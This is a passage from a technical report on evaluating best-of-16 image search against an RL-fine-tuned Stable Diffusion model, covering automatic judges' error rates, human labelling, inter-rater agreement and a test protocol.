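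The change in the mix of prompts added 0.108 to the loss. The choice of image within each prompt changed it by −0.009, indistinguishable from zero. For best-of-16, that choice lowered the loss by 0.094, so picking the highest-scoring image helped. The experiment therefore confirms that accuracy on random images doesn't carry over to released ones, but the main reason is hard prompts, not overrated images found by the search. It may understate the effect of overrated images, since both models belong to the Qwen family and could share mistakes. The size of the gap also depends on how the threshold is set. Calibrating on one image per prompt, instead of pooling all 16, lowered the loss on released images to 0.196.

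Having more candidates makes a judge's task harder in another way. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking a verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one. If a judge picks the verified answer over each alternative 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it picks that answer over all seven only 48% of the time.

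### Best-of-16 against a fine-tuned model

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar had people check the selected images. To see which gets correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium more often, the study compares best-of-16 with the ordinary model against a single image from a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, with GenEval's detector as the reward. The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's style but were not in the training data, and 140 of them use objects that the detector can't recognise.

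The scorer for best-of-16 was the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B, used in the same way as VQAScore. Two other systems evaluated the results. The vision-language judge Qwen3-VL-8B answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The second system applied GenEval's rules to the output of OWLv2, an object detector that was not used in the fine-tuning.

Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the scorer, the number of candidates and one main test in a time-stamped plan, though the plan was kept in a private repository rather than a public registry. The test counted an image as correct only if both evaluators, a detector and a vision-language judge, passed it. Best-of-16 got 58.8% and the fine-tuned model 68.0%, a gap of 9.3 points before rounding (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). The detector alone put the fine-tuned model 9.6 points ahead, but the judge alone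 put best-of-16 ahead by 2.0.

Bhatnagar then had people label images as correct or wrong. For each prompt, one person labelled the image selected from 16 candidates and a random image from the fine-tuned model, without knowing which was which. The last two columns of the table give the share of images labelled correct, and the share of those labelled wrong, that each evaluator passed. In each column, the first number is for best-of-16 and the second for the fine-tuned model.

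| Evaluator | Best-of-16 | Fine-tuned | Gap, in points | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | – | – |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Both must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% |

People rated the fine-tuned model ahead of best-of-16 by about half as much as the detector did, and the vision-language judge found no difference. That judge passed 41 of the 118 wrong images from best-of-16 but 18 of the 96 from the fine-tuned model. Bhatnagar explains that a similar model had ranked each best-of-16 image above 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to be wrong in ways that such models miss.

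This explanation fits the numbers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The two sets of wrong images also come from different generators and often from different prompts, and the judge might tend to pass images with the ordinary model's usual mistakes. Labelling random images from the ordinary model would separate the two causes, and a smaller sample of 80 prompts included such images. When both evaluators passed an image, people agreed 97% of the time for random images and 98% for selected ones, so selection didn't noticeably weaken the stricter rule of requiring both to pass.

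### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Let $q$ be the share of a method's outputs that are correct. If an evaluator passes a share $t$ of the correct outputs and $f$ of the wrong ones, it reports

$$v = tq + f(1-q)$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for two methods, the reported gap between them is $t-f$ times the real one. A judge that passes 95% of correct images and 20% of wrong ones would shrink every gap by a quarter but still rank the methods correctly. A real gap can disappear only if the error rates differ between the methods. If the vision-language judge had passed 18.8% of the wrong images from both methods, it would have reported a gap of 4.2 points.

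Solving for $q$ gives a way to correct the result:

$$q = \frac{v-f}{t-f}$$

With the judge's error rates on selected images, the formula gives 70.4% for best-of-16, matching the human result. With its error rates on the fine-tuned model's images, the formula gives 76.5%, about six points too high. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the outputs used to measure the judge's errors resemble the outputs being tested.

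A judge's error rate can differ between generators even without a search. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, had people label 6,240 images of things to count, such as chairs, drawers and the leaflets of a clover, then tested five open vision-language models as judges. Every combination of judge and instructions gave a smaller gap between two image models than people did, by 7.5 to 25 points. When they added a third image model, all four combinations they tested ranked it and one of the others in the opposite order from people. Some judges matched the human average almost exactly while disagreeing with people about individual images, because their wrong passes and wrong failures cancelled out. Newer commercial models also made errors. GPT-5.5 counted the clover leaflets correctly in only 60% of the images in which people could count them.

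The detector in Bhatnagar's study made a different mistake by rejecting correct images, and it did so more often for images selected by best-of-16 than for those from the fine-tuned model. Most of the difference came from its colour check, which uses the same classifier as the fine-tuning reward. On prompts that specify colours, it passed 81.8% of the correct fine-tuned images and 60.7% of the correct selected ones. Replacing the classifier with one trained elsewhere cut this difference only slightly in the first human check and by almost half in a second one. Fine-tuning may have led the model to produce colours that any check of this kind recognises easily, though Bhatnagar did not test this. The detector favoured the fine-tuned model, whose training reward it resembled, while the evaluator built like the search's scorer favoured the search.

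### Why the average hides two different results

Of the 398 prompts, 79 ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On those, people found best-of-16 to be 36.7 points behind the fine-tuned model. On the other 319, it was 2.2 points ahead, though the interval includes zero. The overall gap therefore depends on the share of position prompts in a test. The vision-language judge's scores showed a gap of only 6.3 points on the position prompts, so they did not reflect most of the largest difference in the study.

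A better scorer can't fix this, because the ordinary model rarely draws the right layout. A person checking eight of its images per prompt found a correct one for 51.9% of the position prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92.4%. On prompts without a position, checking three of the ordinary model's images was enough to match the fine-tuned model. This procedure somewhat favours the ordinary model, since mistakenly judging any of the eight images correct counts as a success.

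Bhatnagar also tried a scorer with 38 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. People judged its choices correct for 75.4% of prompts, compared with 71.1% for the smaller scorer choosing from the same images and 77.6% for the fine-tuned model. Part of the gain over the smaller scorer may be luck, because the two automatic evaluators together measured a gain of less than one point when averaged over all possible sets of 16 candidates. On position prompts, the larger scorer was still 34.2 points behind the fine-tuned model.

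### How far to trust the human labels

Three people who were not authors made 6,371 labels across every task in the study, including tuning the detector and checking whether judges could count. The first human comparison used 796 images. Bhatnagar added it after seeing the two evaluators disagree, and its result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The second comparison therefore matters more. Bhatnagar fixed its plan before drawing the images, and the gap was 6.5 points (interval 2.0 to 11.1). Among the wrong images in this comparison, the vision-language judge passed 40.9% of the selected ones and 6.7% of the fine-tuned ones.

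The two comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same prompts and share 140 of the 398 selected images. Two researchers made nearly all the labels, and most images have only one label. The labels cover only whether an image matches its prompt, so they can't show which method makes better-looking pictures. Nobody has labelled any images from FLUX.1-dev, where the automatic evaluators measured a gap of 8.1 points.

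### Which evaluators make different mistakes

Held-out reward models take little compute to run but can miss important differences between outputs. Bhatnagar did not use PickScore in the search or fine-tuning, and it gave the two sets of images almost identical averages, 23.32 for best-of-16 and 23.31 for the fine-tuned model. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, scores from PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward had rank correlations of only 0.35 to 0.42 with the evaluator's judgments of whether images matched their prompts. VQAScore reached 0.74, and the judge that answered separate questions reached 0.93. The 0.93 figure overstates that judge's accuracy, because the evaluator answered the same questions and combined the answers in the same way.

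Bhatnagar's results suggest that using a judge from another family, which is common advice, isn't enough. Idefics3-8B, which has a different developer and underlying language model, passed 32.2% of the wrong selected images and 17.7% of the wrong fine-tuned ones. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original judge, passed 33.1% and 14.6%. In the second comparison, the gap was 0.8 points according to both judges and 6.5 according to people.

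Large score differences are more likely to hold when the judge changes. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating images from several reference pictures, replaced its usual judge, Gemini-3-Pro, with GPT-5.4. The same three models stayed on top, while some lower places changed. Scores range from about 86 to below 50, so an error of a few points rarely changes the leaders. The stable top three do not show that either judge's scores match human judgments.

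Object detectors make different mistakes from language-model judges, which makes them a useful second check. But GenEval's detector has become less reliable as image models have improved, because it stays the same while generators start to draw correct objects in ways it doesn't recognise. This problem is known as benchmark drift. In *EPIC* (2026), which introduces another method for steering image models, GenEval rejected 227 outputs, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. Judges like GPT-5.5 can be lenient, so the true number may be lower, and the audit did not cover images that GenEval had passed. Bhatnagar's human labels also suggest that GenEval rejects correct images. On prompts with objects that GenEval covers, its official code passed 70.4% of the correct images from best-of-16 and 83.8% of those from the fine-tuned model.

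Drift makes small GenEval differences between search methods hard to interpret. GenEval2 replaces the old detector with a vision-language model that answers separate questions, but this brings back the risk that the judge shares errors with the search's scorer. Evaluators trained on human ratings can also be wrong. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples in which EvalMuse, trained on 40,000 such ratings, makes mistakes on counting and on prompts that say what to leave out.

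For a few tasks, a program can compare the output with an exact answer, but someone still has to write the matching rules. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) scored mathematics answers under four sets of rules, from identical strings to equivalent fractions and percentages. The rules that read only plain numbers couldn't score percentages, intervals or sets, so a comparison using them would silently omit those answers. With images, the program also has to read the picture correctly. Bhatnagar used text-recognition software to score images for prompts that ask for written text. With that scorer, about six images from the ordinary model did as well as one from a model fine-tuned for text. A vision-language model judged that comparison, and in a hand-checked sample, only 81% of the images it passed were correct.

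The choice of wrong examples in an accuracy test affects which evaluator looks best. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) tested eight set-ups for checking statements about 400 videos. When the false statements denied that an event had happened, one set-up always scored highest, even though it kept most of its accuracy on those statements without seeing the video. When the false statements closely matched the content of the true ones, a different set-up scored highest. For a search, the relevant wrong examples are the wrong outputs that its scorer selects.

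### How well people agree

Human labels are only useful as a reference if different people would give the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person answered at random with their usual frequencies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

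In an audit by Yin and colleagues, two people agreed on 88% of 1,806 decisions about single requirements, but kappa was only 0.46. Most answers were "yes", so chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement. Bhatnagar's two researchers agreed on 98 of 100 images in the first comparison, with a kappa of 0.95.

Raters often disagree because the rules are unclear, not because they are careless. In one of Bhatnagar's checks, two people agreed on 361 of 407 images, and many of the disputes were about colours, such as whether a cut watermelon counts as pink. After all the labellers got written rules for such cases, the two agreed on 396 of 408, though they knew that some of the images were in dispute. In the counting study by Li and colleagues, two people gave the same count 98% of the time when both thought an image was countable. For pictures of traffic lights, they agreed only 86% of the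 time on whether the image was usable. *DefaultShift* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.64 among three raters, even for questions as simple as an object's colour and its background.

### Goals with no agreed right answer

People can check whether a picture contains four bananas, but beauty can't be checked this way, and there is little evidence about judging it. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), a vision-language model judged images on visual quality and accuracy to the prompt together. Its choice matched people's in about 70% of the image pairs where both clearly favored one image, compared with 50% for guessing.

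For beauty, people's preferences are the goal, so a fresh group of raters is the best available check. They can catch at least the crude exploits, as they did with the over-optimised pictures in the experiments by Zhai and colleagues. But an average preference can hide disagreement. If six people in ten like vivid colours and four dislike them, a search that always picks the most vivid picture wins 60% of comparisons and makes the result worse for the other four. Quick side-by-side comparisons may also favour pictures that are striking at first but that people soon tire of.

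Persuasiveness is harder to check, because the text may deceive the people who measure it. If the score is how far readers change their minds, a false statistic that they believe counts as a success, even without any rating error. Asking readers whether the text seemed honest doesn't help much, since those who believed the statistic would say yes. A more useful test would measure persuasion with one group of readers and have someone else, with the sources and enough time, check every claim. It could also measure whether readers keep their new opinion after they see the best reply from the other side.

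### A test protocol

The following procedure tests whether a search improves outputs enough to be worth using. It assumes that people can check whether an output meets the goal.

1. Write down the scorer, the number of candidates, the prompts and one main comparison before generating any test outputs. Tune everything on other prompts, and use plenty of them. Bhatnagar chose a rule for stopping weak candidates early on 87 prompts, where it cost 1.2 points of accuracy. On the test prompts it cost 7.2.
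2. Use prompts that resemble the intended use, and name the groups to report separately, such as prompts about position. With 398 prompts, the margin of error on the gap was about five points either way. A margin of two points would take roughly 2,200.
3. Run the complete search, including any stopping rule, and keep exactly what a user would receive. For each prompt, also keep one random candidate from the same generator and the result of best-of-N at equal cost. The random candidate shows what selection added, and best-of-N shows whether a more elaborate search was worth the trouble. Record how often the system returns nothing.
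4. Have people label all these outputs in random order, with the method hidden. The same person should label every output for a given prompt, so that a strict or lenient rater affects all methods equally. Write the rules for borderline cases first, have a second person label at least 100 outputs, and report both raw agreement and kappa.
5. Run the automatic evaluators on the same outputs, including at least one that works differently from the scorer. Calculate $t$ and $f$ separately for each method. *DefaultShift* includes a check of this kind, which found that an automatic colour label was right for 93% of one model's images and for 90% and 91% of two faster versions' images. If the rates differ between methods, correct each result with its own rates before using the evaluator on more prompts. This takes many wrong outputs. A false-pass rate of 35% measured on 118 of them has a margin of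 about nine points.
6. Repeat the labelling at a smaller and a larger number of candidates to check the choice of N.
7. Look for changes that nobody requested. For *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a vision-language model answered four yes-or-no questions about visual style for every test image, without regard to the prompt. Compare several outputs for the same prompt as well, to catch any loss of variety.
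8. Repeat the test with new random seeds. In the same work, the score of a whole benchmark run varied by 1.3 points for one image model and 2.4 for another when each prompt got a single image. Averaging four images per prompt halved this.
9. If the system releases only outputs that pass a threshold, set the threshold on complete runs of the search and not on single candidates.

Yin and colleagues give a method for the last step. For each possible threshold, they run the whole search on held-out prompts, take the average loss $\bar L$ of the $n$ images it releases, and calculate

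$$\bar L + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true average loss is higher than this. They then use the most permissive threshold for which the result stays below the chosen limit. If one tries 201 thresholds and wants at most a 10% chance of any error, $\delta$ has to be 0.1 divided by 201. With 175 released images, the second term is then 0.15, so a limit of 0.30 requires an observed loss of at most 0.15.

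In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues used a less strict version that doesn't adjust for the number of thresholds. It reduced the loss of released images from 0.310 to 0.162, but the system returned an image for only 44% of prompts, down from 57%. The loss came from a vision-language model, so they also had people examine the released images. The share of these images with at least one unmet or uncertain requirement fell from 38% to 28%.
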